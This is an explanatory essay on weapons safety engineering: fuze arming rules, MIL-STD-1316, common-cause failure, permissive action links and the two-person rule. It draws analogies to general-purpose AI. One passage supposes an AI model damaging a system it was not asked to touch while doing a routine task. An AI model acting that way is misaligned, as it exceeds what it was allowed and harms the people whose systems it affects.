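# System safety for munitions and other inherently dangerous systems, and what it offers AI

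## What weapon safety guards against and what it leaves alone

Munitions safety is the branch of engineering concerned with keeping bombs, shells, missiles and mines from harming people by accident. Weapons engineers cannot remove the dangerous part of their product, as safety engineers in most industries would like to do, because the weapon needs it to work. All explosives are inherently hazardous, as Fowler (1999) reminds new designers at the US Navy's weapons laboratory in China Lake, California, in *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles*. Designers can, however, isolate the explosive from anything that might set it off while people or equipment are within range. The stated aim of the Department of Defense's general standard, *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E), is to protect personnel from accidental death and injury, and property from accidental destruction. Munitions safety therefore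 does not cover destruction that a commander has ordered.

### One bomb, from magazine to target

General-purpose bombs of the Mk 80 series, which US Navy aircraft carry under a wing or in a bomb bay, are about 45 percent explosive by weight, according to *Aircraft Bomb Ammunition and Associated Components*, part of a Navy training manual. Each bomb is a munition, which the British Ministry of Defence's *Defence Ordnance, Munitions and Explosives (OME) Regulations* (2024) define as a complete device charged with explosives, propellants or similar material for military use. The warhead is the part of a munition that does the damage. In a missile it is a separate section, while in a simple bomb the explosive-filled body does the same job. A weapon's intended effect is the destruction that its makers built it to cause and that a commander orders.

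Bombs are stored without fuzes. The Navy ships the bodies with plastic plugs in the threaded wells where the fuzes will go. The main charge is hard to set off because bombs must tolerate reasonable heat and the knocks of ordinary handling. Any explosion at this stage is an accident, since nobody has ordered the bomb's use.

The crew fits the fuze when loading the bomb. A fuze keeps a munition safe until launch, then arms it and sets it off. *Bombs, Fuzes, and Associated Components*, from the same manual, explains that the fuze holds the sensitive explosives. A blow or an electrical pulse fires a small detonator, which sets off a booster charge, which sets off the main charge. A fuzed bomb therefore contains everything it needs to explode. In a common design, the only thing preventing an explosion is a barrier between the detonator and the next charge, which stops the shock wave if the detonator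 goes off by mistake. Arming changes the munition from this state, in which it cannot function, to one in which it can. Fowler defines a fuze as armed when any firing stimulus, intended or not, would make it work.

Suppose a sailor on the flight deck finds a bomb whose fuze has armed itself. Nothing has exploded and nobody is hurt. MIL-STD-882E calls this a hazard, a condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event that unintentionally kills or injures someone or damages property or the environment. Fuze engineers count a failure even if no mishap follows, and Fowler classes inadvertent arming as a failure of the safety system whether or not it causes an explosion.

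In flight, an explosion under the wing would kill the crew. The crew may also have to jettison the bomb in an emergency, and it should then hit the ground or sea without exploding. A jettisoned bomb can fall in much the same way as one dropped in an attack and hit with much the same force, so the fuze has to distinguish the two by physical conditions that only a deliberate attack produces.

When the pilot releases the bomb on a target, it travels the first part of its path unarmed. The Navy calls this distance safe air travel. Fowler describes the same idea as a safe-separation envelope, the space around the launching aircraft within which a detonation would endanger the aircraft and the people aboard. An explosion inside the envelope is an accident, even though the pilot wants one a few seconds later. Designers sometimes adjust this boundary when a target might shoot back, accepting a little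 more danger from their own weapon to reduce the danger from the enemy.

A bomb is supposed to explode at impact, and one that does not explode when its user wanted it to is a dud. Fowler distinguishes two causes. If the fuze received all the correct signals and still did nothing, the fuze itself was a dud. If conditions after launch were wrong and the fuze stayed safe, the munition failed but the fuze worked as its designers intended.

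### Why safety and reliability pull apart

A fuze's safety features can keep a weapon from working when its user wants it to. In the Falklands War of 1982, Argentine aircraft hit British ships with bombs that did not explode, four of them in HMS *Plymouth* on 8 June alone. One explanation, given in *Argentinian Skyhawk*, is that the pilots flew so low that their bombs did not always have time to arm before they struck. The arming delay, which exists to protect the aircraft that drops the bomb, would then have protected the ships as well.

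The problem is starkest for nuclear weapons. Under the policy set out in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorizes it, and never in any other circumstances. *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) equates "always" with reliability and "never" with safety. Brewer works at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. Sandia also used the two words as the title of a film, completed in 2010, about what the National Security Archive describes as a complex and sometimes chequered safety effort. An article in War on the Rocks credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming the "always/never" dilemma. His version concerns command as much as hardware. Leaders want to prevent any launch without a legitimate order, but they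 also want retaliation to be certain after a surprise attack.

According to Fowler, the device that arms a conventional warhead must not fail unsafely more than once in a million opportunities, and it may also have to work on command with a reliability as high as 0.995. At that reliability, the permitted rate of failing to work is 5,000 times the permitted rate of failing unsafely. Improving either the safety or the reliability of such a device does not normally improve the other.

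Each independent lock added to a fuze makes accidental arming less likely but makes a real attack more likely to fail. Fowler allows each lock to fail unsafely once in 1,000 opportunities. Suppose the same lock also sticks shut in 2 of every 1,000 real attacks. An accident arms the bomb only if every lock fails open, so the probabilities multiply. An attack succeeds only if every lock opens, so each new lock is one more thing that can stick.

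| Locks | Accidental armings per 100,000 accidents | Duds per 100,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 400 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 599 |

The second lock is worth the 200 extra duds it causes, because it cuts accidental armings a thousandfold, enough to reach the required one in a million. The third makes the weapon safer than required, but it pushes the number of duds past 500, the maximum for a reliability of 0.995.

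These figures hold only if the locks fail for unrelated reasons. Fowler gives the example of two mechanical locks that seem independent but depend on the same housing, so a crack in the housing may make both fail. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event defeats two or more safeguards. Suppose one accident in 10,000 defeats both locks together. The two-lock bomb then arms about 10 times per 100,000 accidents instead of 0.1, so the second lock adds much less protection.

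Designers can recover reliability by adding a second fuze. General-purpose bombs may carry one in the nose and another in the tail. If either can set off the bomb, and each has two of the locks described above, duds fall from 400 per 100,000 to fewer than 2 per 100,000, while accidental armings double to 0.2 per 100,000. The conflict between safety and reliability is therefore greatest within a single device, and extra hardware can reduce it. The earlier warning about shared causes still applies, though. If a bomb is dropped from too low an altitude, both fuzes may have too little time to arm.

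Safety is also much harder to demonstrate by testing than reliability. To support a reliability of 0.995 with 90 percent confidence, an engineer needs about 460 successful trials in a row. To support an accident rate of one in a million with the same confidence, the engineer needs about 2.3 million trials without a single accidental arming, more than any weapons programme could run. Splitting the requirement between two locks helps, because each has to meet only one in 1,000. But Brewer estimates that even at one in 1,000, a single nuclear safety subsystem would need about 700 tests without failure to give 50 percent confidence, and then only for one subset of conditions. He concludes that standard testing cannot prove the numerical requirements. Engineers instead assert that a design meets them, based on physical principles, limited tests, quality control and expert judgment.

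That is also why the Department of Defense distinguishes safety from reliability. Engineers working on reliability identify what has to function, while those working on safety study how things fail. For safety, they prefer features that protect without having to act, because a mechanism that must act in time is hard to rely on in a burning aircraft.

### Accident, unauthorized use and unacceptable use

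A bomb can do terrible harm without any accident. A thief might steal it, fit the right fuze and set it off, or a lawful crew might follow orders to drop it on a building that nobody should have attacked. In both cases, every component would work to specification. It is therefore useful to ask separately whether the weapon can go off by accident, whether the wrong person can use it, and whether its intended use is acceptable, because a good answer to one question is no evidence about the others.

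Safety engineers and the boards that check their work are responsible for preventing weapon accidents. The US Air Force's board for conventional weapons is the Non-Nuclear Munitions Safety Board. In a November memorandum, the Department of the Air Force (2025) required safety analysis to cover the hazard of "inadvertent warhead detonation" for every Air Force munition under the board's authority. That authority extends to guidance parts that steer a weapon from its launcher to safe separation, when a malfunction most directly threatens the aircraft. The instruction does not extend the board's review to where those parts take the warhead afterwards.

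Guards, access rules and locks keep weapons from the wrong people. Measures that stop an unauthorized person from using a weapon they have obtained are called use control. For nuclear weapons, the Department of Defense has a separate security standard, which starts with denying unauthorized access and, if that fails, requires forces to regain control immediately. But the department's definition of nuclear weapon system safety also includes unauthorized actions, along with accidents, errors and acts of nature, and the "never" of always/never covers them all. The engineering problems still differ, because a thief, unlike lightning, may study a lock and try again. Use control also makes "always" harder to achieve, since a weapon is useless if its authorized user cannot unlock it.

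Lawyers, commanders and political leaders decide whether an intended use is acceptable. The Department of the Air Force states that the board's safety analysis "does not constitute legal review", and it also requires a legal review for any munition that meets its definition of a weapon. A safety certificate means that the weapon is unlikely to kill the people who store, load and carry it, and does not address harm to the people it is used against. Similarly, the foreword to the Ministry of Defence's regulations lists members of the public, British defence personnel, the environment and the ministry's own assets as what munitions safety protects, and does not mention the people at the target.

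This body of practice interests people who work on artificial intelligence because they also want to keep an ability that can cause harm. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks its developer did not specify one by one. If it can find flaws in software, a company can use it to repair its own servers and an intruder can use it to break into them. If it can reason about pathogens, it can help a vaccine designer or someone planning an attack. Removing the ability would also remove the benefit, and a model can do great damage while performing as well as its developer hoped. All three questions about the bomb have counterparts in AI. A model working on a routine task may damage a system it was not asked to touch, a criminal may gain access to it, and an authorized customer may use it for a purpose that others have good reason to reject. Even with better training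 against unprompted damage, someone would still have to decide who should have access and, after checking customers' identities, what those customers may ask for.

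## Fuzes that arm only after launch, from the First World War to MIL-STD-1316F

Most fuzes of the First World War and earlier had only one safety mechanism, and a broken pin could arm them. Their explosives typically sat in line, with an open path from the detonator to the main charge, so if heat or a knock fired the detonator, the rest of the explosive could go off too. *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a briefing by the engineer Stephen Redington from the U.S. Army DEVCOM Armaments Center, the Army's research centre for weapons and ammunition, says that warheads with these fuzes were prone to explode unintentionally. It attributes most of the safety rules that followed to the deaths of soldiers and civilians.

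Fuzes of the Second World War had to meet a new requirement that they arm only after sensing two independent environments. An arming environment is a physical condition of launch or flight, such as acceleration. The scale of wartime production helps explain the requirement. In September 1942 the US Army asked for a million proximity fuzes, which used a small radio to explode a shell near an aircraft without hitting it. If one in a thousand had gone off at the gun, about 1,000 shells would have exploded among the Army's own crews. *APL and the VT Fuze*, a 1962 history from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that developed the device, gives the designers' limit as one muzzle burst per million rounds. Two independent mechanisms together could meet that limit, while a single spring or switch was unlikely to.

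### From the magazine to the target

Firing a gun subjects the shell to forces that do not occur in a magazine or on a lorry, so a designer can use those forces to arm the fuze only after launch. According to the naval history site NavWeaps, a proximity fuze had to survive up to 20,000 times the force of gravity while spinning at up to 28,000 revolutions per minute. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery, Volume 1*, a US Navy textbook, names the forces a fuze can use and the order in which they occur.

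In the magazine, locks hold a barrier between the detonator and the next charge, or keep the detonator out of line with that charge. Engineers call this an interrupted explosive train. The textbook's first requirement is that dropping or jolting the fuze must not arm it.

When the gun fires, the shell accelerates forward and every loose part inside the fuze presses towards the rear, an effect called setback. A small weight held forward by a spring will slide back under setback and release a lock. A shell dropped on a steel deck also accelerates sharply, but only for an instant, so the designer can make the lock respond to the longer push of a gun.

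Meanwhile, the spiral grooves in the barrel spin the shell. The spin throws parts outward from the shell's axis, which can open a second lock. A shell that rolls off a rack turns far too slowly to open it.

The fuze should still not be armed when both locks have released. The path from detonator to main charge opens only after the barrier has moved or the detonator has swung into line, and the designer sets this arming delay to last until the shell has reached safe separation from the gun crew. For the proximity fuze, the delay was 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the shell left the muzzle, or about 260 to 430 yards at the 2,600 feet per second that the textbook gives for such a shell. The armed fuze must then tolerate "creep", the forward drift of loose parts as air resistance slows the shell, without firing before it reaches the target.

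Two locks on a fuze can both respond to the same environment. The textbook's worked example is a fuze for 40-millimetre shells, in which one set of locks held back the firing pin and another kept the detonator out of line. Spin released both sets, so anything that spun the fuze fast enough would have removed both protections at once.

The proximity fuze depended on the launch for its power as well as its arming. The shock of firing broke a glass vial of battery fluid, and spin then spread the fluid through the battery, so the fuze had no electric power until the shell had been fired. Mercury in a switch short-circuited the firing circuit until the spin drove it out. Inspectors spun samples of the switches to time how long the mercury took to leave, put them through rough handling and X-rayed them.

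### The rules of MIL-STD-1316

The Navy issued the first MIL-STD-1316, the American standard for fuze safety, in June 1967. Revision A, the Defense Department's *Fuze, design safety, criteria for* (1970), replaced both the Navy's document and a separate 1969 standard. NATO's close counterpart is STANAG 4187.

Fowler sets out the central rule as it stood in the 1990s. A fuze must have at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent arming without the other. Different environments must release them, and at least one feature must respond to something the fuze senses after the munition begins to move, or after launch. Designers should also avoid using any environment the fuze might meet earlier in its life to release a feature. A feature is independent if its integrity does not depend on whether the others work or fail.

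The rule follows from the effort to eliminate single-point failures, in which the failure of one element makes the whole system fail. Fowler's example is a barrier that a spring constantly pulls towards the armed position while one lock holds it back. If the lock fails, the spring arms the fuze. Because tests can hardly show that one lock is good enough, Fowler advises designing the fuze so that a single failure cannot arm it.

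The standard also limits how often the safety system may fail, and the limits differ by phase. They appear in the 1998 revision, *MIL-STD-1316E*, and the Armaments Center gave the same figures in 2024.

| Phase | Unintended arming, at most | Unintended functioning, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before the munition leaves the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
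| Between leaving the tube and safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

"Functioning" means that the fuze sets off its explosive, whether or not it has armed. The limit on arming loosens by a factor of 1,000 between storage and flight. The standard gives no reason alongside these figures, but the physical situation suggests one. The first phase can last for decades and puts everyone near the weapon at risk, while the last lasts only a moment. A fuze that arms slightly early also still needs something to fire it. An explosion inside the barrel would probably kill the crew, so the limit on functioning there stays at one in a million.

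Engineers estimate these rates with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Where two failures must both occur, their probabilities multiply. Where either is enough, the probability is A + B − AB. Simply adding the probabilities can give impossible results, such as a 150 percent chance of at least one head when three people each toss a coin. Redington thinks a calculation that depends on probabilities below one in a trillion misses the point, because the tree's main purpose is to show that the design has no single-point failure. The tree's results also depend on the assumptions used to build it.

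A manufacturing error can also go undetected in the required tests. Fowler describes a technician who mistakenly hardened a launch latch during heat treatment and did not report it. Tiny cracks formed in the metal. The latch broke in drop and safety tests, even though the unit had passed every test that the military's fuze test standard required.

### Environments and events

*Design Methodology for Safe and Arm Devices* (Sauerlaender, 2001) calls the choice of arming environments the most important decision in the design. Ideally each environment is unique, meaning that it occurs only during or after launch. Few environments are, so the designer must usually find one whose strength or duration distinguishes it from everything else that can happen to the weapon, including accidents.

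A launch command does not meet that test because it is an event, a signal that a person or computer may send in error or that a stray voltage may imitate. It shows at most that someone or something asked for a launch, much as a user's stated purpose shows an AI model only what the user typed. Sustained acceleration is an environment, and it is evidence that the munition really has left.

Lalbahadur (2018), in *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I*, gave a conference of fuze engineers a harder case. A missile receives a signal of intent to launch. One second later, the umbilical cable connecting it to the launcher disconnects. The missile's guidance processor then reports that an accelerometer has measured ten times the force of gravity for eight seconds. Lalbahadur presented this as an invalid arming environment and asked the audience to choose the reason: the launch signal is an event,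 the disconnection is an event, both are events, or the fuze does not sense the acceleration directly.

Each objection has some merit. A crew can send the signal too soon, and a cable can come loose on the ground. The processor's report is more appealing because it describes a real environment, but the fuze receives only a message about that environment. Fowler asks how a fuze could tell a valid message from one generated by an out-of-control computer. Unless the message includes information the fuze can use to check it, the guidance computer itself would have to fail unsafely no more than once in a million times, which is usually too expensive to achieve.

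Fowler allows one exception. An action taken to start a launch may count as an environment if the resulting signal irreversibly commits the munition to complete the launch, because after that signal there is no safe weapon left on the launcher to protect. Even then, the signal can release only one of the two required safety features, and the other must stay locked until movement or flight.

A physical condition may also be poor evidence of launch if the weapon can produce it itself. Some missiles carry a thermal battery, which is inert until activated and occasionally activates by accident. If the fuze were designed to treat battery power as a sign of launch, an accidental activation would remove a safety feature while the missile was still in its rack. Fowler prefers acceleration, air pressure or some other physical effect from outside the weapon.

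How the environment operates the lock also matters. Sauerlaender compares a lock that acceleration moves directly with one that depends on an electronic sensor. The electronic version converts acceleration into a signal, sends it along a wire, amplifies it, processes and checks it, amplifies it again, and converts it back into motion. Each step adds parts that can fail, and electrical interference can enter along the way.

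A falling bomb undergoes no violent launch, so its fuze has fewer distinctive conditions to sense than a missile's and tends to need a more complicated safety system. The best safety record Fowler reports is for a family of Navy missile devices that use launch acceleration. More than 175,000 of them entered service between 1957 and his 1999 report without a single safety failure. If each device counts as one trial, this record rules out only failure rates above about 13 in a million with 90 percent confidence, so it does not by itself establish a rate of one in a million. But each device was handled for years, so there were more opportunities to fail than this count assumes.

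### When two features share a cause

If two independent safety features each fail once in 1,000 opportunities, both fail together once in a million, which just meets the limit. Suppose that 1 percent of each feature's failures come from a cause that defeats both. Those shared failures happen at a rate of 0.01 × 1 in 1,000, or 10 in a million. The other 99 percent are still independent, and they coincide at a rate of (0.99 × 1 in 1,000) squared, or about 0.98 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, eleven times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

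| Share of each feature's failures that defeats both | Failures of both features per million opportunities |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1 percent | 2 |
| 1 percent | 11 |
| 10 percent | 101 |

A third feature would barely help if the same cause defeated it too. The total would fall only from 11 in a million to just over 10.

Testing the features one at a time would not reveal the problem either, because each does fail once in 1,000 opportunities, as the designer promised. To show with 90 percent confidence that shared failures occur less than once in 100,000 opportunities, engineers would need to test the complete device about 230,000 times without seeing a shared failure. They therefore have to look for shared causes in the design. Fowler's list of what to compare includes the physical separation of the features, their parts, the type of energy they use and the signals that release them.

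He gives an electronic example of what they might find. Each input reaches the fuze as a steady voltage, although labels such as "intent to launch" and "first maneuver" suggest separate environments. A single stray 28-volt signal that leaks into the wiring can then look like all of the inputs and open both safety features.

### What revision F added

Revision F, which the Defense Department published in August 2017, gave common-cause failure its own definition. Janow (2012), then head of the Army Fuze Management Office, had previewed the draft in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*. Under the new definition, components that fail from a single cause, such as heat, count as a common-cause failure even if they fail in different ways. In a common-mode failure, components fail in the same way, for example as open circuits, but not necessarily from the same cause. Earlier writers,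 including Fowler, had used "common mode" for both. The draft required at least two of a fuze's safety features to be independent and to minimize the potential for common-cause failure.

Electronic fuzes had made the matter more pressing. Many have no moving barrier, and their explosives sit permanently in line, as they did in the First World War, but no explosive in the train is sensitive. Only a specific, powerful electrical pulse will set off the first one, and the standard forbids any initiator in such a train that 500 volts or less could fire. Safety then depends on switches called energy interrupters, which replace the barrier and keep the firing energy from building up.

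A simple switch can fail closed, which lets energy through. The draft of revision F therefore required two safety features to control at least three energy interrupters, or breaks in the energy path. At least one interrupter had to be a static switch, which is either open or closed. At least one had to be a dynamic switch, which must keep operating for the charge to build up and so does not arm the fuze if it sticks. The draft also required at least two separate logic devices, because a single chip controlling every switch would be another shared cause of failure. The foreword to the published standard, which Lalbahadur reproduces, lists the rules on energy interrupters among the significant changes.

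The published text also defines "armed" numerically. A fuze with a barrier counts as armed once the barrier's position would let the explosion through at least 0.5 percent of the time, with 95 percent confidence. A fuze without a barrier counts as armed once the available energy reaches the maximum its initiator can receive without being expected to fire. By either definition, a fuze is armed long before anyone could rely on it to work against a target.

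Two of the draft's requirements limited how the rest of the weapon could affect the fuze. The first, functional isolation, required the control of safety features to be separate from other processes in the munition. If separation was technically impossible, any component involved, including software, counted as part of the fuze and had to meet the whole standard, and the designer had to justify the arrangement to the review authority. The second, dedicated logic, required the circuits that control arming to do nothing else. A missile maker could save parts by using the guidance computer to control arming as well, but the computer would then have to meet the fuze standard, and every later change to its guidance software could affect safety.

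Revision E already required detailed analysis and testing wherever software directly controlled or removed a safety feature. The draft of Revision F specified the method, a NATO guide called AOP-52. The published version added a section on logic devices, included software development procedures in the required analyses, and referred designers to advice on counterfeit electronics and cybersecurity.

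Analysts are still reluctant to rely much on software. According to Redington, Army review guidance puts the failure probability of software and microprocessor logic at around 100 percent. An analyst can assume that the program always fails and stop examining that branch of the fault tree, provided that another safeguard, such as a mechanical lock, must also fail and is reliable enough to meet the limit alone. This avoids a long argument about the probability of a programming error, but it also means that good code does not improve the calculated safety of the design.

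*MIL-STD-1316E* required an electrical fuze to shed its firing energy within 30 minutes of a failure or of the end of its arming life. In two smaller changes, Janow's draft replaced the 30-minute limit with a time as short as practical, and required that no single failure or common cause should disable the means of shedding the energy.

The US military's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1*, dated 27 February 2023, is a one-page confirmation that the existing standard remains valid, and it did not add to these rules. Janow had expected a new edition of NATO's STANAG 4187 to eventually replace revision F. NATO issued its standard in June 2022, but the American one stayed in force, and by August 2026 the military's fuze standards group had begun revision G, according to *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026).

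They list artificial intelligence, hypersonic weapons, new logic devices and unmanned munitions among the pressures on the standards. Small drones are difficult because they may give a fuze few signs that an attack has begun. Fowler notes that a device that arms on acceleration is useless in a munition whose acceleration never exceeds that of gravity, and a drone that takes off gently offers little else that is unique to an attack. Its operator may also want to call off the attack and bring it home. A Pentagon memorandum of July 2025 nevertheless told weapons boards to answer requests to arm small drones within 30 days. The standards group has written separate guidance for fuzes under remote control, where the signal to arm may come from an operator many miles away.

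## Permissive action links and the two-person rule, from 1960

A fuze that senses when a bomb has left an aircraft cannot detect whether the pilot had permission to drop it. Members of Congress saw this problem when they toured NATO bases in Europe in November and December 1960. American law required the United States to keep possession of its nuclear weapons, but some were aboard allied aircraft on the runway, ready for quick take-off. Chet Holifield, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), told a secret session that the American role amounted to "token custody".

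Holifield feared that someone might seize the weapons in a country with an unstable government, in what he called a "Colonel's Revolt". Protection against accidents would not stop a rebel who flew off and dropped the bomb, because its fuze would detect the same physical conditions as in a real attack. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) traces the separate effort to keep weapons safe in fires and crashes. To prevent unauthorized use, Harold Agnew, a scientist advising the committee, suggested putting an electronic device in each weapon, with the master control held by Americans. The nuclear weapons laboratories soon began to develop one.

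### Kennedy's order of June 1962

President John F. Kennedy took up the problem within three months of taking office. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* includes a presidential memorandum of 6 April 1961 on securing nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorized use. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, also stopped sending weapons to the European allies until plans for locks were under way.

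Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962 in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). He based the order on a review by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who had asked what a lock was supposed to achieve. Wiesner listed four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

1. Stop a single mentally disturbed person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirement of American control.
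3. Prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in combat.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought that existing measures achieved the first aim at least in part. The fourth could not be achieved until engineers could build a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. He based his programme on the best equipment available and how quickly the government could install it, rather than on any one aim.

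Wiesner offered Kennedy five options. The narrowest covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert, and would cost $2.9 million. Kennedy chose the broadest, which covered all the nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would fire them. Wiesner estimated that it would cost about $23 million and expected installation to finish by August 1964. In March 1963 the government gave the work the highest national priority in the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

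The first equipment was crude. Many bombs and long-range missile warheads would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take this lock would get a mechanical combination lock as a stopgap. The programme had no specific hardware for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon that Wiesner called a particularly difficult problem because it was so small and likely to be deployed so far forward.

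Officers at any level of command could hold the number. Wiesner reassured sceptics that, if necessary, the government could release it to the American custodian in the field and restore the weapon's earlier readiness. But the government would be most tempted to do this in a crisis, when the third aim matters most. The lock would then still stop an ally who did not have the number, but not the custodian.

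### What the lock does and where it sits

A permissive action link, or PAL, prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon until someone enters a prescribed code. The correct code only allows arming to begin, and the weapon's other safety devices still have to operate before it can detonate.

Fuze designers can use an accelerometer to detect a launch, which is better evidence than a launch command. But an accelerometer gives the same reading whether or not the launch is authorized, so designers of permissive action links (PALs) have to rely on a signal and make it hard to guess or obtain.

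Successive generations of PAL made guessing harder. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) describes the earliest electromechanical type as a four-digit switch, which allows 10,000 possible codes. Later types use six digits and then twelve, and they lock after a limited number of wrong entries. If a PAL permits five attempts, someone guessing at random has a 1 in 2,000 chance of opening a four-digit version and a 1 in 200,000 chance of opening a six-digit version with a single valid code. The limit on attempts matters as much as the length of the code, because without it a thief with enough time could try every code.

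Some later permissive action links accept more than one code. Wiesner had already seen that choosing codes was a problem of communication and management. If every weapon shares a code, headquarters can unlock them all with a short message, but one leak compromises them all. Separate codes limit the damage from a leak, but headquarters then has more to send and keep track of during a war.

Engineers also developed ways to make a weapon useless to whoever holds it. The Department of Defense describes two. A command disablement system lets a person disable essential parts of the warhead without an explosion, as troops might do if an enemy were about to overrun them. An active protection system senses an attempt to reach critical components and damages or destroys them without human action. Neither is on every American weapon, but both come closer to Wiesner's fourth aim than a lock alone can.

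The position of the lock determines what it protects. In the mailing-list message *The secret code is 00000000*, the computer scientist Bellovin (2004) distinguishes a PAL, which is part of the weapon, from a control on the missile or aircraft that carries it. A control on the missile can prevent a launch, but it doesn't protect a warhead that someone has removed. A PAL stays with the warhead, behind the same tamper-resistant barrier as the parts it guards. In 1962, Wiesner recommended that engineers build an improved lock into the electronics of all future weapons, with add-on locks as an interim measure.

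### Two people, each able to catch the other

A code does not stop a technician who has legitimate access to a weapon during maintenance from misusing that access. The military relies on the two-person rule for that, and the Department of Defense considers it the most important part of procedural security. At least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon, and both must know the task well enough to detect an incorrect or unauthorized act by the other.

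The U.S. Air Force also applies the two-person rule to launch sites. Under certain conditions, a two-person team must continuously guard a site that contains operational codes or a missile with its warhead section. Some PALs apply the same idea by requiring two different codes at nearly the same time, so nobody who knows only one can unlock the weapon.

The two-person rule offers little protection if both people are untrustworthy, so the military screens everyone who works with the weapons. Before certifying someone, officials carry out a security investigation and a medical evaluation, read the personnel file, check professional qualifications, and interview the candidate, who can then disclose anything that might affect the decision. Screening continues after certification, and an official can remove anyone whose judgment comes into doubt.

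Two people, like the two locks in a fuze, give less protection if they do not fail independently. Suppose one certified person in 1,000 would misuse a weapon given the chance. If officials pair people at random and nobody influences their partner, about one pair in a million would consist of two dangerous people. Now suppose a dangerous person can persuade an otherwise reliable partner one time in 100. About 21 pairs in a million would then misuse the weapon, almost all of them because of persuasion.

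Screened officers sometimes break rules together. NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes* reports that a 2014 Air Force investigation found 11 missile officers guilty of using cocaine and ecstasy. Investigators then discovered that 34 officers had been cheating on their monthly certification exams, and 92 eventually lost their certification. Cheating on an exam is much less serious than stealing a weapon, and nobody tried to launch one. But the exams were part of the evidence that officers were fit for the job, so the cheating weakened both the screening and the trust between colleagues.

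The rule also cannot stop a bad order sent through the correct channels. Two officers can confirm that an order is authentic, but they cannot tell from its code whether the president acted on a false alarm. The president has sole authority to order the use of American nuclear weapons. No member of the Cabinet can block that order (Jacobson, 2018, *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*). Use control is meant to carry out the president's decision faithfully, even if the decision is mistaken.

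Preventing unauthorized use of nuclear weapons gets harder once a war has started. An article in War on the Rocks argues that American controls focus on preventing use before the president has authorized any. After a first limited strike, commanders need flexibility to fight, and the danger of an unauthorized launch rises just when leaders are trying to keep the war small.

### Why commanders resisted

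General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted in 1962 that locks were useful where foreign troops might get hold of a weapon. He was much more doubtful about locks on weapons that only Americans could reach. He told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that a rushed locking device could leave American forces "disarmed in effect". In a nuclear war, an explosion might destroy the headquarters that held the code, or communications might fail, leaving troops with weapons they could not fire.

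Poor communications in Europe gave him good reason to worry. Holifield recalled one base that depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. Later analysis supported the broader fear. Blair (2014), a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of nuclear command arrangements, describes declassified studies that all found that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. Successive presidents had given senior commanders conditional authority to launch. Such delegation makes retaliation more certain, but it also makes safety depend on the judgment of more people.

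The committee that had pressed for locks thought Kennedy was going too far. Holifield wanted locks on weapons on allied soil but saw little point in risking delay on American ships. White House, State Department and Pentagon officials had argued for treating the NATO allies uniformly, but the committee rejected that argument. Military politics also played a part. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, writes that senior generals considered Kennedy too young and too liberal, and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them.

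The Navy's missile submarines went without PALs for a long time because they carried no foreign crews, an enemy was very unlikely to capture one, and sending a code to a submerged submarine is difficult. The Navy relied instead on procedures that required many people aboard to cooperate. Submarine crews now need an authorization code from outside to launch, as do the crews of land-based missiles and strategic bombers. This control is part of the launching system, so it is not equivalent to a PAL in each warhead.

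The Air Force has also made sure that the loss of its launch crews would not prevent a launch. Air Force Global Strike Command says that Minuteman III missiles can accept radio commands from an aircraft even if every launch officer in the missile complex has been compromised.

### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that the Air Force's Strategic Air Command had quietly set the unlock code for its silo-based Minuteman intercontinental missiles to eight zeros. Blair, who had served in a Minuteman launch crew in the early 1970s, recalled a checklist step in which the crew confirmed that nobody had dialled in any digit other than zero. In his account, the command worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock that might delay a wartime order. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, believed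 that he had personally arranged for the locks. When Blair told him about the zeros, he replied that he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

The Air Force denies that a code of eight zeros ever enabled a Minuteman missile. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported this reply, which came after the story spread in the press and the House Armed Services Committee asked for an explanation. According to Commonplace Facts (2020), the Air Force reasoned that a crew must first enable the missile, and two separate launch centres must then command it to launch, with codes that the centres do not store.

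Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. According to the 1973 technical manual, the switches on the enabling panel normally stood at 00000000, and the launch checklist had no step for entering a different code. The March 1978 manual did have such a step. The Strategic Air Command had replaced the panels in 1977 because it wanted to let one crew member sleep on duty, according to its official history for that year. To allow this, it had to remove the enabling code from the launch centre and send it with the launch order instead.

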